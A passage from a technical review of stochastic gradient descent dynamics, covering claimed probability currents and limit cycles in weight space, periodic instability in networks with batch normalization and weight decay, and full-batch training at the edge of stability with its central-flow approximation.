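Even if we accept the field as given, it does not support the paper's claim. The stationary distribution is exp(−Φ) for every λ, so the weights are always most likely to be near the two minima, and the density at the origin is always 78 per cent of its peak. Once λ exceeds e^(−1/4), about 0.78, noiseless paths near the origin circle it. But a next-order calculation shows that they slowly spiral in, so the origin is a resting point and not the centre of a limit cycle.

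### The noise in three small networks

Chaudhari and Soatto measured D for three small networks to find out how unequal the noise is in practice. The first was a convolutional network with 13,338 weights, trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The second was a fully connected network trained on the same digits shrunk to 7×7 pixels. The third was a convolutional network with 26,982 weights, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Almost all the eigenvalues of D were close to zero, and its rank was between 0.3 and 2 per cent of its dimension, so minibatch noise pushed the weights in only a small fraction of the available directions. The eigenvalues looked nearly the same at 20, 40 and 100 per cent of the way through training.

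This is good evidence against equal noise, and therefore against a Gibbs distribution of the loss. But it is not evidence of circulation, because that depends on whether D commutes with the Hessian, and the paper does not report the Hessian. A low rank can also conflict with the paper's starting assumption. If the loss is flat and the noise is zero in some directions, the weights never move in those directions, so the stationary distribution depends on where they start.

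### The 100,000-epoch run

The evidence for loops comes from one long run. Chaudhari and Soatto trained a fully connected network with 16 hidden units on 30,000 of the 7×7 digits from five classes. Training lasted 100,000 epochs (passes through the data), with the learning rate held at 0.001 after the first 1,000. They saved the weights after each epoch and discarded those from the first 1,000.

They then looked for periodic motion. A Fourier transform of the change in each weight from one epoch to the next showed extra power at low frequencies, without sharp peaks, and a slight upward trend at high frequencies. The autocorrelation, which measures how well a weight's value predicts its value a given number of epochs later, remained significant at very long lags. They expected Brownian motion to give a flat spectrum and an autocorrelation that vanished quickly, and took the difference as a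 sign of j.

That comparison is partly mistaken. The steps of a random walk are uncorrelated, but its position at one time is strongly correlated with its position much later. A better comparison is the noisy quadratic of the previous section, where the autocorrelation after k steps is (1 − ηh)ᵏ. The paper does not give the batch size of the run, but if it was 100, each epoch had 300 steps. In a direction with curvature h = 0.001, the autocorrelation would then take about 3,300 epochs to fall by a factor of e. We should therefore expect long correlations in a network with nearly flat directions, whether or not its weights move in cycles.

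The spectrum is more informative. The table compares it with the spectra of three simple processes, each sampled once per epoch. The first three rows are standard calculations and not results from the paper.

| Process | Autocorrelation of a weight | Power in the epoch-to-epoch changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free random walk | Long | Equal at all frequencies |
| Settled noisy quadratic, no current | Long in flat directions | Lowest at low frequencies, then rising |
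| Weights still sliding downhill | Long | Concentrated at low frequencies |
| Chaudhari and Soatto's network | Long | Extra at low frequencies, slight rise at high ones |

The rise at high frequencies fits SGD that has settled on a noisy quadratic loss, but no settled process in detailed balance would produce the extra power at low frequencies. So either a probability current was present or the weights had not settled.

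The second explanation seems more likely. With the same 300 steps per epoch, a direction with curvature 10⁻⁵ takes about 330,000 epochs to settle, more than three times the length of the run. Chaudhari and Soatto also report that the full gradient stayed large and shrank only about threefold over the 100,000 epochs, which they attribute to j. But a fixed learning rate keeps the gradient from vanishing even without a current. The average size of the gradient is constant in a stationary distribution, so the run was still settling unless the whole decline took place in the epochs they discarded.

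*Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent* (2018) provides a way to check for this. In a stationary distribution the average of ‖w‖² is constant, and expanding ‖w − ηg‖² shows that the average of w · g must then equal η/2 times the average of ‖g‖². On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with a learning rate of 0.1, the two running averages met during a 100-epoch run. Smaller learning rates took longer. If the time needed is proportional to 1/η, then 100 epochs at 0.1 correspond to 10,000 epochs at 0.001, ten times as many as Chaudhari and Soatto discarded. (A higher learning rate during those first epochs would have shortened the wait.)

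The way examples were sampled may have made slow drift easier to see. Most training code shuffles the data and uses every example once per epoch. Once an example has pushed the weights one way, it can't do so again until the next epoch, so the noise is anti-correlated. *Anti-Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) confirmed that this correlation disappears when examples can repeat within an epoch. On a quadratic with noise that does not depend on the weights, the pushes almost cancel by the end of each epoch. With m steps per epoch, the remaining noise variance is (ηhm)²/12 times that from independent batches, or less than a hundred-millionth at h = 0.001 in the example above. If the weights were saved once per epoch, the noise in a flat direction would then nearly vanish, leaving the slow slide downhill. The 2017 paper does not specify which sampling scheme its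 run used.

On a quadratic loss without momentum, the autocorrelation of any weight is a sum of terms that decay without oscillating, because the eigenvalues of H are real. This is true even when the weights circulate, as in the tilted-noise example. The Fourier transform of a single weight therefore has no sharp peak, so the lack of one isn't evidence against a current either.

### What momentum adds

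The theory leaves out momentum, although Chaudhari and Soatto trained their networks with it. An optimiser with momentum keeps a running velocity v and updates it before moving the weights:

v ← βv − g, then w ← w + ηv

where β is usually about 0.9. The state of training now includes the velocity as well as the weights, and a path can overshoot a minimum and swing back. On a quadratic with curvature h, this happens when ηh is greater than (1 − √β)². With β = 0.9 and η = 10⁻⁴, any direction with curvature above about 26 oscillates. At h = 100, one oscillation takes about 71 steps, and its amplitude falls by a factor of e every 19 steps. So momentum produces real oscillations with no noise at all, but they die out well within an epoch of 300 steps, and momentum of this kind can't explain the low frequencies in the 100,000-epoch run.

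Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, extended the theory to include momentum and tested it on much larger networks. They took five standard convolutional networks that others had trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and trained them for ten more epochs. Performance had converged, but the weights kept moving. The squared length of each step stayed nearly constant, and the squared distance from the starting point grew as a power kᶜ of the number of steps k.

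The constant speed has a simple explanation. In their model the noise covariance is σ²H, and the average squared step is

η²σ² tr(H) / (B(1 − β²))

Kunin and colleagues could not compute σ² tr(H) directly, so they estimated it from one run of ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier. That single estimate then predicted the speed at other learning rates, batch sizes and momentum settings. This is fairly strong evidence that minibatch noise in a roughly quadratic valley sets the speed late in training. (They acknowledge that the Hessians of trained networks often have some negative eigenvalues, which the model does not allow.)

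Physicists call this growth in distance anomalous diffusion. An ordinary random walk has c = 1, and a steady drift has c = 2. In the ResNet-18 experiments, c depended on the learning rate, the batch size and the momentum. Raising the learning rate lowered c, so the distance grew more slowly over time. Kunin and colleagues attribute this to correlations in the velocity. They argue that the weights oscillate more at higher learning rates, and part of each movement undoes an earlier one. However, c can also be below 1 without oscillation. On a noisy quadratic without momentum, the weights stop spreading along each direction after roughly 1/(ηh) steps. Directions with many different curvatures stop at different times, so their combined spread can look like a power law with c below 1.

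In all five networks, the weights moved steadily farther from where they started. If the weights as a whole had been following a closed loop that took less than ten epochs, that distance would have fallen at the end of each loop. Slower loops, or small ones hidden within the larger drift, remain possible.

### Rotation in position and velocity

Kunin and colleagues did find rotation, but in a different space, that of position and velocity. They tracked the weights of ResNet-18 along two eigenvectors of the Hessian whose curvatures differed by a factor of about six. The weights spread about equally far in both directions, as they do on a quadratic when D is proportional to H. When they plotted position against velocity for each eigenvector, both paths were noisy and turned clockwise, at different rates.

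The direction of rotation is very weak evidence of limit cycles. Position increases when velocity is positive and decreases when it is negative, so any bounded path must go clockwise on a plot of velocity against position. A pendulum jostled by air at a constant temperature does the same, even though it is in thermal equilibrium. The rates are more informative, because the theory predicts faster oscillation where the curvature is higher, and the dominant frequencies in the Fourier transforms were distinguishable between the two directions in weight space.

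Rotation in position and velocity also does not imply a current among the weights themselves. In the stationary distribution of Kunin and colleagues' model, position and velocity are independent and the average velocity is zero at every position, so there is no net current in the weights. This follows from their assumption that the noise covariance commutes with the Hessian. They derived the current in position and velocity from the model and did not measure it in ResNet-18.

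They also reject the limit cycles, for the reason shown in the √2 example above. A path closes only if the frequencies in all directions have whole-number ratios, and a real network has many unrelated frequencies. They expect the paths of the current to fill whole level surfaces instead.

### How far from detailed balance?

Minibatch updates can violate detailed balance with little practical effect. Angelini, Cavaliere and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-like relaxation is equivalent to Metropolis dynamics in discrete optimization*, using a problem with no continuous weights. The task is to colour the nodes of a graph with five colours so that connected nodes differ, and the loss is the number of edges whose ends share a colour. Their SGD-like algorithm proposes a new colour for one node, checks a random fraction b of the edges, and accepts the change if the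 number of conflicts among those edges does not rise.

They compared it with the Metropolis algorithm, a standard method from physics that checks all the edges and sometimes accepts a worse colouring, with a probability set by a temperature. Metropolis satisfies detailed balance exactly. For a Gibbs distribution, detailed balance requires the ratio between the probabilities of a move and its reverse to depend only on the change in loss. Angelini and colleagues show that for the minibatch version, the ratio also depends on how many edges gain and lose conflicts. At b = 0.9, a move that creates one conflict and removes none is 0.10 times as likely as its reverse. A move that creates two conflicts and removes one changes the loss by the same amount, but the ratio is 0.17.

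Yet the two algorithms behaved almost identically. Angelini and colleagues matched each b to the temperature at which both algorithms reached the same plateau in the loss, for example b = 0.92 to a temperature of 0.49. With this matching, the loss curves, the time taken to find a hidden solution and the correlations over time also agreed closely, even when the algorithms got stuck far from equilibrium. Averaging the mismatched ratios gave a good estimate of the matching temperature. Breaking detailed balance can therefore have almost no visible effect on the quantities people usually track. It is unknown whether the same is true of neural networks, and Angelini and colleagues leave continuous problems to future work.

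Theory gives no general answer for SGD. *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (2026) finds that in linear regression without regularisation, SGD changes from equilibrium to non-equilibrium behaviour at the interpolation threshold, where the model becomes complex enough to fit every training example. In equilibrium, the response to a small push must match what the spontaneous fluctuations predict, and the paper tests whether it does. Huang and Deng's review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), goes further and describes persistent currents as a feature of trained deep networks, but it supports this with work that it calls theoretical, including Chaudhari and Soatto's paper.

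A direct test would compare pairs of weights, or pairs of directions, in a run that has settled. Under detailed balance, the correlation between x₁ now and x₂ a little earlier equals the correlation between x₂ now and x₁ a little earlier. In the tilted-noise example, the two correlations at a time lag t are (T/4)e^(−t) and (T/4)e^(−3t), so at a lag of one unit the first is more than seven times the second. A brief search found no such measurement, or any other direct measurement of a probability current, among the weights of a trained network.

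## Periodic instability in networks with batch normalization and weight decay

Networks that combine batch normalization with weight decay, as most image classifiers do, can cycle even without the minibatch noise that drives the cycles Chaudhari and Soatto looked for. The training loss repeatedly falls to near zero and jumps back up for as long as the learning rate stays fixed. But this happens only if the network can fit its training data almost perfectly and training continues long afterwards, so it rarely appears in runs of ordinary length.

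### Scale invariance

A batch normalization layer takes the outputs of each unit over the current batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If we multiply the weights feeding into a unit by a positive constant α, the outputs and their standard deviation both grow by the factor α, and the normalized outputs stay the same. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the variance, so this fails very close to zero.) Writing w for all the weights of this kind, and holding any others fixed,

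L(αw) = L(w) for every α > 0

Differentiating L(αw) = L(w) with respect to α at α = 1 gives w · ∇L(w) = 0, so the gradient is always perpendicular to the weights. Differentiating with respect to w gives ∇L(αw) = ∇L(w)/α, and differentiating again shows that the curvature scales as 1/α². Halving the weights therefore doubles the gradient and quadruples the curvature. These results hold for each minibatch loss as well as for the full loss.

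Now let r be the length of w and u = w/r its direction. A gradient step gives

w − η∇L(w) = r(u − (η/r²)∇L(u))

Only the direction of the weights affects the network's output, and that direction moves as if the learning rate were η/r², where r is the norm of the weights. This effective learning rate rises when the weights shrink, even if η is constant.

### An objective without a minimum

Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step:

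w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w)

This is gradient descent on L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖². People usually add the penalty to prevent overfitting by keeping the weights small, but shrinking the weights of a scale-invariant network does not change the function it computes. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) concludes that the penalty has no regularising effect in such networks and instead changes the effective learning rate.

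The penalised objective has no minimum, because shrinking any nonzero w lowers the penalty and leaves the loss unchanged. It has no stationary point either, because its slope in the direction of w is λr, which is never zero. The objective keeps falling as w shrinks towards zero, but at w = 0 the weights have no direction and the network's output is undefined.

Gradient flow copes with this. The squared length r² shrinks as e^(−2λt), the direction moves downhill faster and faster, and the loss never rises. Finite steps are a different matter. The descent lemma needs an upper bound M on the curvature, and near zero there isn't one. If the sharpness is S₀ at unit length, it is S₀/r² at length r, and it exceeds the threshold 2/η when

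r² < ηS₀/2

So at any fixed learning rate, weights that shrink far enough become unstable wherever S₀ is positive.

### The norm balance

What stops the weights from shrinking is the gradient itself. Because it is perpendicular to w, Pythagoras' theorem gives the new length after a step:

r′² = (1 − ηλ)²r² + η²g²/r²

where g is the size of the minibatch gradient at unit length. The gradient always lengthens the weights and weight decay always shortens them. Dropping the tiny term in (ηλ)², the two balance when

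r⁴ = ηg²/(2λ)

With η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and g = 1, this gives r² = 10 and an effective learning rate of 0.01. If g stays constant, the balance is stable, and small deviations shrink by a factor of e every 1/(4ηλ) = 5,000 steps. That is about 13 epochs on 50,000 images with a batch size of 128.

At the balance, the effective learning rate is √(2ηλ)/g, which depends on η and λ only through their product. Li, Lyu and Arora call this product the intrinsic learning rate in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (2020). Cutting η tenfold also cuts the effective learning rate tenfold at first, but once the weights have shrunk to their new balance, the effective rate is only √10 (about 3.2) times lower than before the cut. Li and colleagues use this partial recovery to explain why training loss and test error often gradually rise again after a scheduled drop in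 the learning rate.

In practice g falls as the network fits its data, and the balancing value of r² falls in proportion. If g drops to 0.01 in the example, r² shrinks toward 0.1, which would raise the effective learning rate to 1. But if S₀ is 20, the weights become unstable as soon as r² falls below 1, well before they reach the new balance. With a negligible gradient, r² shrinks by a factor of e every 1/(2ηλ) = 10,000 steps, so going from 10 to 1 takes about 23,000 steps, or 59 epochs.

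### The cycle

Lobacheva, Kodryan and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Periodic Behavior of Neural Network Training with Batch Normalization* that real networks go through this process repeatedly. They trained a three-layer convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 1,000 epochs, with a batch size of 128, a weight decay of 0.001 and a constant learning rate. In their main experiments, every trainable weight was scale-invariant, and they used neither momentum nor data augmentation (random changes to the training images).

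In one cycle of the small network at η = 0.01, the loss started high, and the large gradients increased the norm of the weights, which lowered the effective learning rate. Around the time the training error approached zero, the gradients became too weak to offset weight decay. The norm then fell and the effective learning rate rose, until a few large steps moved the weights out of the low-loss region at about epoch 200. The loss rose first, and the gradients, now large, then increased the norm. This brought the effective learning rate back down, which stopped the divergence, and the network began to fit the data again.

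The norm can recover much faster than it declines. In the example above, a gradient of g = 10 during the jump would raise r² from 1 back to 10 in about 50 steps.

Theory predicts that the time between jumps is inversely proportional to ηλ, and the cycles did get shorter at higher learning rates and stronger weight decay. Weight decay alone takes 128 epochs to shrink r² by a factor of e at η = 0.01, and 13 epochs at η = 0.1. The small network cycled on CIFAR-10 at learning rates from 0.003 to 0.3. No cycles appeared at 0.001, where the same shrinkage would take about 1,280 epochs, longer than the whole run. At a learning rate of 1, the loss got stuck at a high value, so the gradients never became small enough for the weights to shrink.

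Two further experiments support this explanation. Lobacheva and colleagues froze the norm at epoch 150 of the run that destabilised at epoch 200, by rescaling the weights after every step. The cycles disappeared. When they froze it at epoch 180, the loss rose once and recovered, and training never destabilised again. They also trained on a subset of 4,500 images with the full gradient, and the cycles persisted with a longer shrinking phase, so minibatch noise cannot be the cause.

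Gradient descent with weight decay cycles between stability and instability even on the two-weight function x²/(x² + y²). The sharpness at a minimum is 2/r², where r is the length of the weight vector, so instability begins when r² drops below the learning rate η. Li and colleagues had earlier used this function to show that two runs from almost identical starting points drift apart as they approach zero, so successive cycles need not be identical.

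In real networks the loss, the norm and the effective learning rate repeat, but the weights do not return to their earlier values. Lobacheva and colleagues found that training settled in a different region after each jump. On CIFAR-10, combining the predictions of networks from different cycles soon worked as well as combining those of two independently trained networks. On CIFAR-100 the networks stayed more alike, with a cosine similarity between their weights of about 0.5 late in training. Because the weights do not follow a closed orbit, these are not limit cycles in the strict sense.

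Test error fell after each of the early jumps and ended lower than in the runs with a frozen norm.

The average update is still the negative gradient of one fixed function, the penalised objective, throughout. But the loss need not fall, even when smoothed over many steps, because this function has no minimum and its curvature has no upper bound.

### When training settles instead

Li and colleagues instead described these networks as reaching an equilibrium in the long run. If the size of the gradient noise at unit length stays roughly constant, as they assumed, the norm and the effective learning rate converge to fixed values, which takes on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps. *Spherical Motion Dynamics* (2020) also proves convergence to such an equilibrium and finds that momentum speeds it up.

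To test whether the equilibrium depends on a run's history, Li and colleagues trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 under five random schedules of learning rate and weight decay. At epoch 500 they gave all five runs the same settings. The accuracies, norms and effective learning rates then converged to similar values, and after a final drop in the learning rate every run reached about 95 per cent test accuracy. The distribution of the network's outputs seemed to settle, but the weights did not, since in related runs they kept moving further from their earlier positions.

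Yet in the same paper, a network trained on 1,000 images with the full gradient easily reached 100 per cent training accuracy but could not maintain it.

The equilibrium and periodic accounts are compatible if g can vary. Lobacheva and colleagues prove that if g stays between ℓ and G, and ηλ is small enough, then r² eventually stays between κℓ and κG, where κ = √(η/(2λ)). In the running example, κ is 10. If g varies only between 0.9 and 1.1, then r² stays between 9 and 11, which is close to an equilibrium. If g varies between 0.05 and 2, then r² can be anywhere from 0.5 to 20, which includes the unstable values below 1. Lobacheva and colleagues suspect that most experiments reporting an equilibrium had not reached the end of the first cycle, because data augmentation kept the gradients large. That seems plausible, but if the network can never fit its data, the gradients may stay large indefinitely,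 and the equilibrium would be real.

In *Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes*, Kodryan, Lobacheva and colleagues (2022) held the effective learning rate fixed and found that training converges at low rates, reaches a "chaotic equilibrium" at intermediate ones and diverges at high ones. With ordinary weight decay, the effective learning rate can change. As a run converges, its gradients shrink, so weight decay reduces the weight norm and raises the effective learning rate until the run no longer converges. In chaotic equilibrium, the gradients stay large enough that they can increase the norm as fast as weight decay reduces it.

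Later work confirms the norm balance for networks that cannot fit all their training data. In their ideal-gas paper, Sadrtdinov and colleagues trained a thin, fully scale-invariant ResNet-18 with 43,692 weights on CIFAR-10 for a million steps. The final norm matched the continuous-time prediction except at large η and λ. Including the squared full gradient, which the continuous-time model omits, improved the match.

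They also trained a wider version that could fit all the images. As in their free-energy experiments, its gradients kept shrinking at low learning rates, and after about 100,000 steps its weight norm was shrinking too. The shrinking norm couldn't destabilise the run, because they adjusted η to hold η/r² fixed. With a fixed η, the effective learning rate would have risen as it does in the cycles.

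The norm can satisfy the balance even when training has not reached equilibrium. Over one complete cycle r² returns to its starting value, so the growth from gradient steps and the shrinkage from weight decay must cancel on average. Itin (2026), in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning*, proves that in any stationary state the balance holds exactly for each scale-invariant group of weights, even if the output layer is also learning or a probability current persists. Itin also measured a difference between forward and reversed pairs of successive weight settings in convolutional networks. In a settled run this difference would show a violation of detailed balance, but these runs may not have fully settled, and slow drift also produces such a difference.

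### Cycles at practical settings

Ordinary networks also have weights that are not scale-invariant, such as those of the output layer. Lobacheva and colleagues trained these weights too, and added momentum and data augmentation. The cycles still occurred with each change alone and with all of them combined. They also occurred with the Adam optimiser and with layer normalization, which normalizes over the units of a layer instead of over the batch. The range of settings that produced cycles became narrower, but it generally included the best-performing settings.

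The length and schedule of training matter more. With augmentation, the first cycle began much later, and a network too small to fit the augmented images did not start one within 1,000 epochs. Most practical runs are shorter than that and lower the learning rate during training. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) notes that changing the learning rate suddenly or letting it become too small can push the norm out of equilibrium, so a run with a learning rate schedule may show neither regular cycles nor a lasting equilibrium.

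On larger datasets the gradients may never become small enough. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs with η fixed at 0.1 and λ = 0.0001. In every normalized layer, the ratio of gradient norm to weight norm converged to about √(2λ/η) = 0.045, which is the norm balance in another form, and stayed there. The run was long enough for a cycle, since at a batch size of 256, which Defazio used in related runs, weight decay alone would have shrunk r² by a factor of e every ten epochs. The balance probably held because the gradients stayed large. The same should be true of language models that see each text only once, because noise in the data keeps their gradients well above zero.

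Strong weight decay can still make the loss jump in such models. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, trained a language model with 187 million parameters on 100 billion tokens (word fragments), and sudden jumps in its loss became more frequent as they raised λ from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1. These are high values; Defazio used 0.05 for a language model of similar size. In small networks trained on MNIST, raising λ produced jumps only with normalization. The large jumps in those networks coincided with long stretches in which the norm was below a version of the threshold derived above that uses the curvature along the gradient instead of the sharpness. This is good evidence that the same instability occurs outside the 2021 experiments, though not that it recurs at regular intervals.

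Reaching the threshold need not cause a large jump. *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers* (Lyu, Li and Arora, 2022) shows that, for a fairly broad class of normalized networks, full-batch gradient descent with weight decay can stay near the threshold while moving toward directions of lower sharpness. Training at a fixed learning rate can be self-correcting in a similar way in networks without normalization.

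## Full-batch gradient descent at the edge of stability

Full-batch gradient descent has no minibatch noise, so a step raises the loss only if it is too long. By the descent lemma, a step cannot raise the loss while the sharpness along it stays below 2/η. In most tested networks, however, the sharpness rises until it reaches 2/η and then hovers there, a regime known as the edge of stability. Many single steps then raise the loss, but the smoothed path still lowers it. That path differs from gradient flow because it keeps the sharpness from rising past 2/η.

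### Sharpness rises to the threshold

Cohen and colleagues documented this regime in 2021. In their basic experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, computing the gradient over all 5,000 at each step. With a squared-error loss and a learning rate of 2/600, the sharpness dipped briefly and then rose for the rest of training, a rise they call progressive sharpening. The sharpness was still below the threshold of 600 when the network classified 99 per cent of the images correctly.

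At η = 0.01 the threshold is 200, and the sharpness reached it partway through training. The weights then began to jump back and forth along the sharpest direction, the eigenvector of the Hessian whose eigenvalue is S. Each jump was larger than the one before, as on a quadratic with S > 2/η. For about 215 steps the jumps were too small to affect the loss much, and it kept falling. The loss then spiked and came back down, whereas on a quadratic it would have kept growing. For the rest of training, the loss rose and fell over short spans but decreased over long ones, and the sharpness stayed at or just above 200.

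A further experiment shows that the learning rate had been limiting the sharpness. At step 6,000 of a run at the edge of stability, Cohen and colleagues cut η from 2/200 to 2/300. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped only when it reached the new threshold.

The same pattern appeared in eleven architectures trained on the 5,000 images, in a small transformer language model, and in three standard image classifiers trained on all of CIFAR-10. With the momentum rule from the section on limit cycles, the ceiling was (2 + 2β)/η instead of 2/η. The main exception was that sharpness typically dropped near the end of training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which penalises a low probability on the right answer. This happened because cross-entropy has little curvature once the network gives the right answer a high probability.

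Before the sharpness reached the threshold, the loss fell at every step. In many of the networks, though not the transformer, the weights also closely followed gradient flow. A small enough learning rate would keep a whole run in this stable regime, but training can then take far more steps. For one standard classifier, a VGG network with batch normalization, the sharpness under gradient flow rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping the sharpness below the threshold throughout would therefore require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. At η = 0.16, where the threshold is 12.5, the network finished training in 329 steps.

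Cohen and colleagues also tried resetting η to 1/S, one over the current sharpness, at every step. The loss then fell at each step, but training took much longer than with η fixed at one over the initial sharpness, even though the fixed rate often raised the loss.

### One cycle in a Vision Transformer

In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), Cohen, Damian and colleagues look closely at how a run recovers. They trained a small Vision Transformer, an image classifier that treats a picture as a sequence of patches, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a squared-error loss and η = 0.01. The sharpness reached 200 around step 2,900.

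Once the sharpness had passed 200, the weights oscillated along the sharpest direction with growing amplitude, and the loss eventually began to rise. Then the sharpness dropped rapidly to below 200. The oscillation shrank, the loss came back down, and the sharpness began to climb again, starting the next cycle. Only one eigenvalue of the Hessian was at the threshold until about step 3,600, when a second one reached it and the weights oscillated in two directions at once.

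A quadratic approximation explains why the oscillation grows when the sharpness is above the threshold and shrinks when it is below, but not why the sharpness itself rises or falls, because a quadratic has constant sharpness.

### Why the sharpness falls again

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, trace the drop to the third-order term in the Taylor expansion of the loss. Let w̄ be the centre of the oscillation, u the unit vector along the sharpest direction, and x the current displacement along u. Then

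L(w̄ + xu) ≈ L(w̄) + x u · ∇L(w̄) + S(w̄)x²/2

One can picture the weights bouncing between the walls of a valley. The last term is the height of the wall above the valley floor, and for a given x it is lower where the valley is wider. Differentiating with respect to w̄ gives the gradient on the wall:

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + (x²/2)∇S(w̄)

(We can treat u as fixed here. It is the direction of greatest curvature, so turning it slightly does not change S to first order.)

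The term xSu changes sign with x and produces the oscillation. The term (x²/2)∇S keeps its sign when x changes sign, so it adds up from step to step. Each update therefore includes a step of −(ηx²/2)∇S, which is gradient descent on the sharpness with a learning rate of ηx²/2. A larger oscillation reduces the sharpness faster. Damian and colleagues call this self-stabilization.

Now let y = S − 2/η be the excess sharpness, and let α = −∇L · ∇S, which is positive when moving down the loss raises the sharpness. Treating α and ∇S as constant, and assuming that ∇S is perpendicular to u, one step gives approximately

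x ← −(1 + ηy)x

y ← y + η(α − x²‖∇S‖²/2)

So x grows while the sharpness is above the threshold, and the sharpness falls while x² is above 2α/‖∇S‖².

With the illustrative values η = 0.01, α = 50 and ‖∇S‖ = 1,000, the sharpness rises by half a unit per step while the oscillation is small and starts to fall once |x| exceeds 0.01. If x is 0.001 when the sharpness crosses 200, iterating the two equations gives a peak sharpness of about 214 after 33 steps. About ten steps later, |x| peaks at 0.029, which adds about 0.08 to the loss. The sharpness then drops to about 181 and returns to 200 roughly 90 steps after the cycle began.

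In the limit of small steps, these equations have the same form as a standard model of predators and prey. Their solutions are closed orbits nested inside one another, so they are not limit cycles. But in the experiments, the cycling died out after a few cycles. |x| settled near the value at which the two forces on the sharpness balance, and the sharpness settled at 2/η. The weights then kept oscillating with nearly constant amplitude.

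Damian and colleagues tested a fuller version of the equations, with coefficients that change over time, on a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a two-layer transformer. This version accurately predicted the loss and the sharpness. They also proved that the equations are accurate under certain conditions, but the proof covers only on the order of 1/(η√α) steps, which is comparable to the length of one cycle. It assumes that α is positive and that only one eigenvalue is near the threshold.

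They interpret gradient descent as approximately minimising L(w) subject to the constraint S(w) ≤ 2/η. This constraint comes from the learning rate and is not written into the code.

### The central flow

Following every bounce becomes very hard once several directions are unstable, because k unstable directions involve on the order of k² interacting quantities and the motion is often chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues instead derive an equation for the time-averaged path, which they call the central flow.

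Suppose again that one direction is unstable. Over a stretch of training, x averages to zero, and we can write σ² for the average of x². Averaging the gradient on the wall removes the term xSu and leaves

dw̄/dt = −η(∇L + (σ²/2)∇S)

where one unit of time is one step. To find σ², they use the observation that the sharpness stays near 2/η. By the chain rule,

dS/dt = η(α − σ²‖∇S‖²/2)

and this is zero only if

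σ² = 2α/‖∇S‖²

The step-by-step equations give the same value. If the sharpness ends a stretch of training where it began, the changes in y over that stretch add up to zero, so x² must have averaged 2α/‖∇S‖². This holds for both violent cycles and steady bouncing, provided α and ∇S stay roughly constant, which helps explain how the central flow can leave out the details of the oscillation.

Substituting σ² into the flow gives

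dw̄/dt = −η(∇L − (∇L · ∇S/‖∇S‖²)∇S)

The expression in brackets is the gradient of the loss with its component along ∇S removed. The averaged weights move along the surface S = 2/η in the direction that lowers the loss fastest on that surface. This is a continuous version of the constrained problem that Damian and colleagues describe.

If α becomes negative, gradient flow alone would lower the sharpness, so σ² is zero and the central flow becomes ordinary gradient flow until the sharpness next reaches the threshold. When several eigenvalues are at 2/η, a covariance matrix replaces σ². A small convex optimisation problem determines this matrix at each moment so that none of these eigenvalues can rise further.

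### What happens to the loss

By the chain rule, the loss along the one-direction flow changes at the rate

dL/dt = −η(‖∇L‖² − (∇L · ∇S)²/‖∇S‖²) = −η‖∇L‖² sin²θ

where θ is the angle between ∇L and ∇S. This is never positive, so the loss along the central flow never rises. Cohen, Damian and colleagues prove the same for any number of unstable directions. They also prove that the loss never falls faster than it would under gradient flow from the same point. If θ is 120 degrees, for example, it falls at three-quarters of that speed.

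The full loss is therefore a Lyapunov function for the central flow, though not always a strict one. The flow can stop where ∇L is zero, but also where ∇L is nonzero and points exactly opposite to ∇S. In the second case, every direction that lowers the loss also raises the sharpness above 2/η. So the flow can at best reach a low loss among weights with S ≤ 2/η, and sharper weights may have a lower loss.

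The loss that people record during training is the loss on the walls, not on the valley floor. Averaging S(w̄)x²/2 with S = 2/η gives

average loss ≈ L(w̄) + σ²/η

In the example above, σ² is 10⁻⁴ and the oscillation adds 0.01 to the loss. The monotone-decrease result applies only to L(w̄), so a recorded loss curve could rise even after smoothing if σ² grew quickly enough. Cohen, Damian and colleagues note that L(w̄) resembles the loss after reducing the learning rate or averaging the weights over recent steps.

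The recorded gradient can be even more misleading, because the oscillation adds 4σ²/η² to its average squared length, which is 4 in the example. The slope of the valley floor only has to be larger than 0.05 to produce the assumed α, so almost all of the measured gradient could come from oscillation that cancels out.

Raising the learning rate η moves the weights faster along the central flow, but it also lowers the sharpness threshold 2/η, which shrinks the region in which the flow can move. Two learning rates can therefore lead to different solutions even without noise, whereas under gradient flow η would affect only the speed.

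### How accurate is it?

Cohen, Damian and colleagues tested the central flow on six architectures. They trained a convolutional network, a ResNet and a Vision Transformer on the 1,000 images. They trained a recurrent network, a transformer and a Mamba model (another sequence model) to sort short lists of numbers. They tried both squared error and cross-entropy for each network. After 10 to 15 ordinary steps, they ran gradient descent, the central flow and gradient flow side by side from the same weights.

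Gradient descent generally stayed close to the central flow, and much closer to it than to gradient flow. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the network's outputs. In the Vision Transformer, it predicted the variance of the oscillation along each unstable direction, even when three directions were unstable at once and the motion looked erratic.

The derivation assumes that the flow keeps the sharpness at 2/η, so this result is not evidence for the flow. The variances and the path through weight space are much better tests. The formulas contain no constants fitted to the run, so no one could have adjusted them until they matched.

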